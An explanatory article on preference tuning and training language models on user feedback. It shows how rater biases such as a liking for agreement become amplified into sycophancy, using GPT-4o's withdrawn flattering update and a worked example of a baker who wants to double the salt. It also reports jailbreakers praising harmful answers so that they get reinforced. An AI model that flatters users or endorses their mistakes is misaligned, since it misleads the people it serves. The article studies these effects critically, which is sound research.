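# Preference Tuning on User Feedback and the Amplification of Rater Bias

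## How models are tuned on human preferences

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which people compare or grade the model's responses, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they liked. A rater is anyone whose judgment is used in this training. Some raters are annotators, whom a company pays to judge responses under written guidelines. Others are users of the deployed product, who leave a thumbs-up or a heart, or rephrase a request because the answer missed the point. Companies have begun to train on this user feedback too.

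Raters also tend to prefer traits that have little to do with quality, such as agreement and length. A systematic preference of this kind is a rater bias, and preference tuning can turn a slight one into a strong tendency in the model. The best-known case is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it.

Preference tuning comes late in training. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The resulting model continues sentences but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning then trains it to imitate example answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes two further kinds of training: preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. The checkable tasks take up a growing share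 of the computing budget. Preference tuning covers what no program can check, which Lambert describes as largely style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

### From a choice to a reward

Suppose a user whose sourdough failed to rise plans to double the salt next time and asks whether this is a good idea. It is not, because salt slows yeast. Response A says so and suggests a longer, warmer rise. Response B praises the plan and calculates the new amount of salt. A rater reads both and picks one.

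A single comparison carries little information, so developers collect many. The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

The next step is to fit a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it returns a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, links rewards to choices:

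$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, raters are equally likely to pick either one. If one response's reward is higher by one unit, raters pick it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by two units, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The probabilities and the loss depend only on differences between rewards, so adding five to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither.

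The formula contains no information about bread or about whether a response is true. If 60% of raters pick the response that praises the extra salt, its reward will be about 0.41 higher than the other response's (the natural logarithm of 60/40), whatever the raters' reasons. The fit is also imperfect in practice. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% of the choices of other annotators.

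### Training the policy

The language model in training goes by the name of policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: for each prompt, a probability for every possible response. The base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, is the model as it stood before preference tuning. A reinforcement learning algorithm has the model answer a batch of prompts, scores the answers with the reward model, shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable, and repeats. The objective is

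$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward. The right-hand term penalizes the tuned policy for moving away from the base policy, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response drawn from the tuned policy, we divide its probability under the tuned policy by its probability under the base policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many draws. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the tuned policy assigns more probability to responses that the base policy rarely gave.

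The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) explains that a reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and that a policy trained to maximize reward without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

For this objective the best possible policy has an exact form:

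$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

At the optimum, a response's probability is proportional to its base probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The optimisation pressure, $\beta$, sets how fast that factor grows. One extra unit of reward makes a response 2.7 times more probable relative to its rivals at $\beta = 1$, and about 148 times more probable at $\beta = 5$. Real training runs only approximate this optimum.

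The penalty weight here is $1/\beta$, as in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), so a larger $\beta$ means harder optimisation. Most other papers, including those on DPO (below), put $\beta$ directly in front of the KL term, so their $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the one used here. For example, a DPO run with $\beta = 0.1$ has $\beta = 10$ in this notation.

Best-of-N selection also uses a reward model, but without training the policy. It draws N responses from the base policy, scores them, and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose the base policy corrects the baker half the time and praises the plan the other half, and the reward model scores praise higher. With N = 4, the user sees a correction only if all four responses are corrections, which has a one in sixteen chance of happening. The size of the difference in reward does not matter, because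 selection depends only on the order.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive limits on this method. Its output can beat a fresh draw from the base policy at most N/(N+1) of the time, or 80% for N = 4. Intuitively, the fresh draw has a one in N+1 chance of being the best of the whole group. The KL divergence from the base policy is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, about 0.64 for N = 4. Earlier papers had treated that expression as exact, but Beirami and colleagues show that it can be far too high. With two equally likely outcomes, as in the bread example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 however large N becomes.

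### Learning without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, learns from the same pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy to give the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the constant cancels, and the loss depends only on the policy, the base policy and the raters' choices. Each update makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the update is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO aims at the same optimum as the longer pipeline and assumes the same model of how raters choose, so dropping the reward model does not remove a bias in their choices.

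Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), learns from single responses labelled good or bad rather than from pairs. For each response the algorithm computes $\ell = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$, which measures how much more probable the response has become since tuning began. It compares $\ell$ with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of the policy's overall KL divergence from the base policy. A good response contributes $\lambda_D\,\sigma(b(\ell - z_0))$ and a bad one $\lambda_U\,\sigma(b(z_0 - \ell))$, and training maximises the average. If training makes a good response more probable only by shifting the whole policy, $z_0$ rises too and cancels the gain. The constant $b$ (written $\beta$ in the paper) acts much like DPO's, so a small $b$ permits a large drift from the base policy. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate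 for unbalanced data. With one good label for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the good ones ten to fifteen times as heavily.

In experiments on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it still beat DPO after 90% of the good examples were removed. That robustness suits product data, because a user normally sees one response and marks it up or down, or more often does nothing. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used KTO for this reason. The alternative is to train a reward model that predicts the user's reaction and then proceed as before. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's use of this approach.

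### Annotators and users

Annotators follow instructions that determine what the data measure. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, trained them, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They asked the annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Even with this supervision, two annotators agreed on only 72.6% of comparisons. Agreement was lower in the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with their contractors on 46% of summaries, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

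Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, compared with less than a cent for a judgment by an AI model. A small contract with a data vendor costs about half a million dollars over six weeks, and the buyer will probably discard much of the early data.

Users give feedback for free, without guidelines or a screening test, but they know what they wanted, while an annotator has to guess. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers and had annotators judge the responses. They concede that an annotator may misread what the customer meant.

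On the other hand, the user wrote the prompt, and someone who has just proposed doubling the salt is less likely to recognise that response A is correct. Labelling is author-coupled when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as in all direct user feedback. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that author-coupled labelling yields more sycophantic models (models that agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy) than independent labelling does, because people favour responses that match their own beliefs, including mistaken ones. Annotators can also judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves. Lambert lists whether they should as an open question, and points out that separating the two roles makes it impractical to collect long conversations.

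There are serious arguments for training on user feedback. Han and colleagues argue that annotators apply priorities set by researchers, while users, whom the product exists to serve, have other goals and contexts. A panel of 40 contractors cannot represent that variety. User feedback also arrives continuously, so developers can keep training on current needs, and Williams and colleagues add that it could let a model adapt to individual users. Feedback is sparse, but a large product can still collect enough of it to train on, as Meta did when only about 0.1% of its assistant's messages received a heart.

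Williams and colleagues list four weaknesses of user feedback. Users like validation. They judge responses immediately, before bad advice has had time to do harm. They cannot see everything the system did, such as whether a booking failed. A few also give dishonest feedback. Han and colleagues found that people seldom reward a refusal, even an appropriate one.

Annotators share several of these faults, though, including rewarding agreeable answers and missing errors. Ziegler's team warned in 2019 that a model has an incentive to exploit quirks in how paid contractors label. Compared with annotators' labels, user feedback is better evidence of what people want from a response but weaker evidence of whether it is right.

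### Error, bias and amplification

Rater errors can be random or systematic, and collecting more data averages out only the random ones. Suppose two responses are equally good, but only one agrees with the user. Raters who click at random will choose the agreeing response half the time, give or take about 5 percentage points in a sample of 100 comparisons and half a point in a sample of 10,000. If raters instead lean towards agreement and choose it 55% of the time, the lean is hard to distinguish from chance in the smaller sample but unmistakable in the larger one. With the larger sample, the reward model learns the lean precisely, as a reward about 0.2 higher for agreement.

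Agreement between raters is not enough to tell error from bias. A bias that all raters share raises the agreement rate, so a figure like 72.6% may partly reflect bias as well as good judgment. Methods that handle error well can also leave bias in place. KTO, for example, gives almost no weight to examples that contradict the current policy very strongly, which Ethayarajh and colleagues count as protection against wrong labels. But where raters disagree, its default settings favour the response that the majority prefers, even when that preference comes from a shared bias.

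As a rule of thumb, Lambert writes, human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preferences have low noise and high bias. "Low bias" here must mean lower than in AI-generated preferences, since Lambert's book also lists sycophancy and a preference for longer answers among the biases that pass from preference data into models.

One can measure amplification by taking a fixed set of prompts in which the user states something false, sampling responses from the base policy and the tuned policy, and counting the share of each policy's responses that endorse the false statement. Shapira and colleagues define this share as the sycophancy of a policy, $S(\pi)$, so the effect of tuning is the rise $S(\pi_{\text{tuned}}) - S(\pi_{\text{base}})$. If the base policy agrees with the user in 50% of cases and raters prefer agreement in 55% of comparisons, a tuned model that agreed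 55% of the time would have reproduced the raters' lean, while one that agreed 85% of the time would have amplified it. Shapira and colleagues prove under what conditions tuning raises this share. The same method works for length, flattery or any other feature that a classifier can detect. It requires access to the model before preference tuning, which someone who only uses a commercial chatbot does not have.

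## From user behaviour to training labels

Besides ratings, a chat product can log which of two responses a user picked, whether they asked for another attempt, how long they stayed and what they typed next. To turn this behaviour into preference labels, the developer has to decide what it implies about the response before it, and most behaviour has more than one explanation.

### What a product can record

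| Signal | Convenient reading | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The response was good or bad | The user liked the tone, or disliked a correct but unwelcome answer |
| Emoji reaction, such as a heart | The user valued the response | Thanks, amusement, or a polite way to end the chat |
| Choice between two responses | The chosen one was better | The user skimmed both, or clicked to make the question go away |
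| Asking for a new version | The response failed | The user wanted several options to choose from |
| Continuing | The conversation was useful | The problem remains and the user is still trying |
| Leaving | The user was disappointed | The user got what they came for |
| Keeping an edit | The edit was right | The user has not checked it yet |
| Undoing an edit | The edit was wrong | The user changed their mind about the task |
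| The next message | Praise or complaint | A new task, or the next step of the same one |

Side-by-side choices most closely resemble the comparisons that annotators make. ChatGPT occasionally shows two responses to one request and asks the user to pick one. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) point out that users have no incentive to choose carefully and that the company cannot insert hidden test questions because it does not write the prompts.

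Continuing and leaving are the hardest behaviours to interpret. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used an AI coding assistant at Google. Conversations in which the developers sounded unhappy lasted about ten turns, compared with six for happy ones and four for neutral ones. A team that counted long conversations as successes would therefore include many in which the user was frustrated. Leaving is also ambiguous. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that users often stop once they are satisfied.

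Whether a user keeps an edit is informative in autocompletion, where users either accept a suggestion or ignore it, but in a chat there may be nothing to accept. Companies also track whether users come back, but Nam and colleagues note that this information comes late and does not show which response was at fault.

The user's next message carries the most information, because it may explain what was wrong. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a paper on personalising models from interaction logs, assumes that users who give feedback are, on average, trying to get a more satisfying response next, though it acknowledges that a follow-up may simply advance the task. "Satisfying" here means satisfying to that user, and a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer they do not understand or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

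### Who reacts

Most responses get no explicit reaction. In the Google logs, developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Their written messages showed a reaction more often, sounding negative in about 7% of turns and positive in 1%.

Users who give feedback are not a random sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses Anthropic's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, warns that they may over-represent both very good and very bad conversations. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a commercial system whose quality was 34% based on raw feedback and an estimated 83% after correction. The 83% comes from a statistical model, but different click rates can easily produce a gap that large. If 80% of users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up while 10% of dissatisfied users click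 thumbs-down, only 29% of the clicks will be positive.

This badly distorts an estimate of average quality. Its effect on training depends on whether the habit of reacting varies with the kind of response. Let $q$ be the share of users satisfied with some kind of response, $s_+$ the rate at which satisfied users react and $s_-$ the rate for dissatisfied ones. Among the reactions, the odds of a thumbs-up are

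$$\frac{P(\text{up} \mid \text{reaction})}{P(\text{down} \mid \text{reaction})} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{s_+}{s_-}$$

A reward model trained to predict thumbs learns the logarithm of these odds. If $s_+/s_-$ is the same for every response, selection adds the same constant to every reward, and the constant cancels when training compares two responses. But users may be more likely to click after a compliment than after a dry, correct answer. If satisfied users react to flattering responses twice as often as to plain ones, flattery gains $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ in reward even when users are equally satisfied with both. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference corresponds to raters choosing the flattering response two times out of three.

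We cannot tell from click counts how much of the observed odds comes from $q$ and how much from the reaction rates. Morandi and Viswanathan ran into the same problem when they tried to recover average quality from simulated feedback. Their method groups conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of all traffic. Its estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the raw average, but only when they supplied rough prior figures for how often users click each kind of thumb. Without those figures, their models were off by 22 to 33 points.

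### Sorting the next message

Users rarely give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so researchers have turned to follow-up messages. A language model has to identify which of these messages contain feedback. Most of this work uses two public collections. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors test and compare models.

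*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts feedback into five types taken from earlier work by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend. One is praise. The other four are negative: the user rephrases the request, says that the response was wrong, says so and explains how to fix it, or asks for missing information. The researchers labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations by hand. Two of them independently labelled about half of the conversations and agreed fairly well on whether a message was positive, negative or neither, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

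GPT-4o-mini did much worse. Given whole conversations, it sorted 55% of messages correctly into those three classes. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The prompt from the earlier study got only 30% of the three-way labels right.

Later pipelines use stronger classifiers. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to classify replies in WildChat. They checked 200 of them by hand and found most of the positive and negative labels correct. Some kinds of message are still hard to classify. At Google, the sentiment classifier labelled pasted error logs as angry, so Nam and colleagues used a second prompt to extract the developer's own words. Their final labels matched human judgment 75% of the time.

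A better classifier does not settle what counts as feedback. Three teams have measured how common it is in WildChat, with very different results:

- Liu and colleagues, labelling by hand, found feedback in 30 of 34 users' second messages.
- Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify all user messages. They report that 27.1% opened a conversation, 40.4% were new requests, 26.5% retried an earlier request with some feedback, 4.8% repeated it without any, and 1.3% expressed praise. Leaving out the opening messages, about 45% of the rest were retries or praise.
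- Peng and colleagues classified 17% of replies as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral.

The samples differ, but the instructions to the classifiers probably matter more. Peng and colleagues instructed their classifier to treat a message as neutral unless the evidence was strong. Jin and colleagues counted any revised request as feedback and showed their classifier only the user's two messages, without the response in between. In one of their examples of a retry with feedback, a user inventing a fictional world asks what wearing a hood signifies there and then asks how different social classes see it, which could just as well be a follow-up question.

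Some feedback is sound but applies only to the person who gave it. A user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. Training on that correction would teach a model to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to classify whether each complaint in a set of real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model classified 47.9% of the complaints as applying to everyone, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its classifications.

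### What users praise

The obvious way to use sorted feedback is to reinforce the responses that drew praise and discourage those that drew complaints. To see what this would reinforce, Liu and colleagues sampled from each dataset 1,000 user messages that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 at random, and scored them with a standard toxicity classifier. In both datasets, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the team read them, they found users praising the model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing.

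The requests that drew praise were the best written of the three groups in WildChat but the worst written in LMSYS. The WildChat result is perhaps because users appreciate a good answer to a demanding question. In LMSYS, many of these requests came from people trying to "jailbreak" the model, that is, to talk it out of its safety rules, and these users praised harmful answers to get more of them. This praise is an attempt to steer the conversation, and a training pipeline that treats it as an evaluation of the answer will reinforce the harmful answers.

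Refusals were a minor cause of complaints, most of which were about answers that had failed in some other way. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and they were about as common before praise as before complaints.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. One run used KTO on the positive and negative labels. In others, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer for the model to imitate, either from the original request alone or with the user's complaint in view. The results for Vicuna with WildChat data show the pattern:

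| Training data for Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (long, complex requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Praise and complaint labels, with KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers to the same requests, complaint visible | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of the complaint helped most on the short questions and hurt performance on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already well specified, and that a model trained to guess users' unstated wishes follows explicit instructions less closely.

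Don-Yehiya and colleagues answer that the feedback is good and the evaluation is at fault. They had models revise flawed responses with and without seeing the user's feedback. In real conversations, a large model fixed the problem the user had raised in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and a small model did so in 53% and 26%. But when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge comparing the two revisions preferred it just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The experiment gives a good reason to distrust AI judges here, but it is weaker evidence that the feedback was right, because a fix in the real conversations meant doing what the user had asked. The AI grader that decided whether a problem was fixed also agreed poorly with human checks on those conversations (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on errors the team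 had planted).

### Rewriting the response the user disliked

Three recent methods use more than a positive or negative label, and one conversation can show how they differ. Suppose the model has advised the baker from the previous section not to double the salt and recommended a longer, warmer rise. The baker replies that the model's answer left out how long and how warm, and adds, "I'm doubling the salt anyway, so tell me how much." This reply points out a real omission but also asks the model to go along with a mistake.

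Jin and colleagues at Meta call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In the first of its two versions, user-guided rewrites, a language model uses the user's follow-up to revise the original response. The two responses then form a preference pair, with the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

A model also reads the user's past messages and lists up to five points about how this person likes the assistant to respond. The paper calls this list a persona. Training then uses DPO with the persona $p$ as part of the input:

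$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^{+} \mid x, p)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^{-} \mid x, p)}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $y^+$ is the rewrite, $y^-$ is the original response and $x$ is the conversation before that response. (The paper prints the formula without its leading minus sign.) The loss falls as the rewrite becomes more probable relative to the original for a user with this persona. Because $x$ excludes the follow-up message, the policy learns to give the revised answer before the user has complained.

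For the baker, the rewrite would probably improve the answer by adding a time and a temperature, but it would probably also state the doubled amount of salt. The rewriting prompt instructs the model to follow safety and ethical guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, but it has no such instruction about facts. The policy then learns from the pair to give the salt figure as soon as someone proposes the plan. If the baker has reacted badly to corrections before, the persona may include a preference for answers that respect the user's decisions, in which case the policy learns to be agreeable with people who fit that description.

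The second version, called user-based rewards, works for requests that got no feedback. The policy generates 64 responses to a request, and an existing reward model scores each one given the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the pair, so the baker's reply affects the pair only through the persona. The online runs weighted the KL penalty at 0.01 ($\beta = 100$ in this notation), so the penalty did little to keep the policy near its starting point.

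To test both versions, Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data from WildChat users. They then had OpenAI's o3, in the role of the user, compare the trained model's answers with the original ChatGPT answers.

| Model | Win rate against ChatGPT's original answers |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites made without the feedback | 46.3% |
| Trained on user-guided rewrites | 52.0% |
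| Trained with ordinary rewards | 47.9% |
| Trained with user-based rewards | 51.3% |

Both versions help, but rewrites made without the user's feedback account for 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained by the first version. Ten people, each judging 50 responses, preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed to the first wrong step in a mathematical solution without correcting it. Training on rewrites that used these hints raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The hints came from careful human annotation of each step, so they were far more reliable than ordinary complaints.

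In the main experiments, the team discarded ChatGPT's responses from the logs and had Llama generate replacements, to avoid training on GPT's output. As a result, a user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer is counted in the training pair against a Llama answer that the user never saw.

### Training a reward model on replies

Peng and colleagues use the replies to train a reward model, which can score responses to any request. Their classifier sorts each reply into one of five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. They drop the neutral cases, which leaves 186,000 labelled responses, and number the other levels from 1 to 4.

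The reward model learns to answer three yes-or-no questions about a response: is its label above 1, above 2, above 3? With $y$ as the label and $x$ as the conversation including the response, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\,\log P(y>k \mid x) + \mathbb{1}(y\le k)\,\log\big(1-P(y>k \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 plus the three probabilities. A response with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 gets a reward of 2.4. This method respects the order of the labels without assuming that the steps between them are equal, and it needs no pairs.

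The baker's reply would most likely count as correcting an error, so the whole response would get a 2. The label does not record that the baker was right to complain about the missing time but wrong to complain about the advice on salt. If many users complain when a model contradicts them, the reward model will learn to give contradiction a low score, as it does vague answers.

A small number of wrong labels can distort how a reward model scores refusals. Users sometimes complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b find such cases and correct the labels, which changed about 572 of them, or 0.3% of the dataset. When they trained a reward model without this correction, its accuracy at preferring refusals to harmful answers was 28.5%, compared with 90.4% for the model trained with it. On harmless requests, where answering is right, the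 uncorrected model's accuracy was higher, at 97.0% compared with 72.0%, so it had learned to favour answering almost regardless of the request. Refusals are rare in WildChat, which is probably why a few hundred labels were enough to determine how the model scored them.

Some labels do not come from users. When a message is unclear, the classification prompt allows the classifier to judge the response instead, marking a good one as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. A further step relabels neutral replies as positive if they closely resemble a nearby message that contained praise. This step added about 12,300 examples. The team checked the idea on 20 of them, and 18 supported it.

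The resulting reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one with a more attractive style. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to real users complaining about long answers that are wrong. On RewardBench, an older general test, their model scored 86.0% and the best conventional one 95.1%. They also used a version of their reward model to tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which raised its average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using a conventional reward model. User feedback therefore need not produce a model that favours superficial style. However, RM-Bench does not test whether a reward model favours agreement with the user's own mistakes, and people who complain about padding may still welcome agreement.

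### Comparing the response with hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a classifier, a rewrite and a reward model. They rely on the fact that a language model can usually improve its answer once it has read the user's reply. Their method computes the probability of each word of the original response twice (strictly, of each token, a word or piece of a word). The first time, the model has only the conversation $x$. The second time, the prompt also contains the user's reply $o$, with an instruction to use this future message as a guide. The training signal for token $y_i$ is the logarithm of the ratio:

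$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. If the reply makes a token less likely, $A_i$ is negative and training lowers that token's probability. If the reply makes the token more likely, training raises it. The paper calls this self-distillation, because the model with hindsight acts as the teacher of the model without it.

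In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they said yes or no only. If the model had seen that objection beforehand, it would have stopped after "YES", so training discourages the words that follow. In another example, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and the method penalises "Hey", "Quick" and "Just". If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities of the original response with and without that message are nearly equal, so training changes almost nothing. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues sometimes saw a slight positive signal after a change of topic.

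The baker's effect on training depends on how the model responds to pressure. If the model would still advise against the extra salt after reading the reply, the words of that advice keep their probability, and training mainly discourages the vague "longer, warmer". If it would give in, the words "I wouldn't" become less likely in hindsight, and training makes the model less likely to say them in its first answer. Training thus turns a tendency to back down when challenged into a tendency to agree from the start. The paper does not test for this, but it warns that the method cannot tell benign signals from adversarial ones.

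Its theoretical result has the same implication. Under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model uses the reply, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the method implicitly maximises the user's own reward function. That function measures what pleases the user, so if a user prefers to hear that the plan will work, a response that says so gets a higher reward.

The effects on ordinary benchmarks were modest and mostly positive. The team trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. The model's score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions. When the team trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, the scores were 50.7% and 84.5%, and performance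 on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly.

The method also adapts quickly to individuals. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who preferred short, casual summaries, a 4-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the team reversed the user's preference, the model soon adapted to the new one. This speed is useful when the preference is about tone, but the method does not limit which kinds of preference the model learns.

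### Quality control without a correct answer

A company that pays annotators can include questions with known answers and drop the people who get them wrong. User feedback usually has no known answers to check against. Cai and Li propose instead showing users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and measuring how consistently each person picks the stronger model's response.

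Suppose that careful raters would prefer the stronger model's response with probability $\mu$. User $j$ has an attentiveness $\eta_j$ between 0 and 1, and chooses the stronger model's response with probability

$$P_j = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A user with attentiveness $\eta_j = 1$ chooses like a careful rater, and one with $\eta_j = 0$ picks either model with equal probability. If $\mu = 0.9$, a user with $\eta_j = 0.5$ picks the stronger model 70% of the time.

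Nobody can observe attentiveness directly, so Cai and Li estimate it with expectation-maximisation, or EM, a standard algorithm for models with hidden quantities. In the simplest case there are two types of user, casual and attentive. The algorithm starts from a guess about how common each type is and how attentive. It then alternates between two steps:

1. For each user, it calculates the probability that they belong to each type, given their choices so far.
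2. It re-estimates the size and the attentiveness of each type, counting every user in proportion to those probabilities.

The procedure stops when the estimates settle. As an example of the first step, suppose the current guess is that half of all users are attentive, with $\eta = 0.98$, and half are casual, with $\eta = 0.2$, and that $\mu = 0.9$. Attentive users then pick the stronger model 89% of the time and casual users 58%. A user who picked it in 8 of 10 comparisons has about a 67% chance of being attentive. For a user who picked it in 40 of 50, the same success rate, the chance is about 97%.

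The choices alone cannot separate $\mu$ from $\eta$. A user who picks one model 60% of the time could be fully attentive ($\eta = 1$) with $\mu = 0.6$, or mostly inattentive ($\eta = 0.2$) with $\mu = 1$. Cai and Li therefore assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for all users, and suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate it by labelling a few dozen examples.

The method was tested on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model determined the attentive users' choices, and the careless users chose at random. Dropping the 20% of users who looked least attentive improved DPO's results in all four main settings. In one, the win rate over the untuned model rose from 63% to 67%. Filtering did not help when both responses came from the same model, so that $\mu$ was 0.5, because attentive and careless users then look alike.

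RLHI filters both users and responses. Jin and colleagues first drop users with fewer than three conversations, and those with more than 100, since heavy use often means an automated script. They then discard any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original response. They also drop pairs in which the rejected response was very short or scored very badly, and pairs with a large difference in score, because these often come from unclear requests. With these filters, user-guided rewrites gained 23.4 points in the user-based evaluation, compared with 2.5 without them.

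Such a large difference means much of the supervision comes from the reward model. A user's complaint affects training only if a model trained on other people's preferences rates the rewrite as better. This protects against malicious feedback, eccentric demands and failed rewrites, but offers little protection against a bias users and annotators share. If the reward model also scores agreement higher, the rewrite with the doubled salt passes the filter, while one that still advises against doubling the salt may not.

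Attentiveness filtering has a similar limit, and it can make a shared bias stronger. Careless clicks pull every measured preference towards 50%. Suppose that 60% of the time, attentive users choose the response that agrees with them, and that average attentiveness is 0.5. The measured preference in the unfiltered data will be 55%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.20. Removing all the careless users raises the preference to 60% and the reward difference to 0.41. Filtering therefore doubles the reward for agreement along with the reward for real quality.

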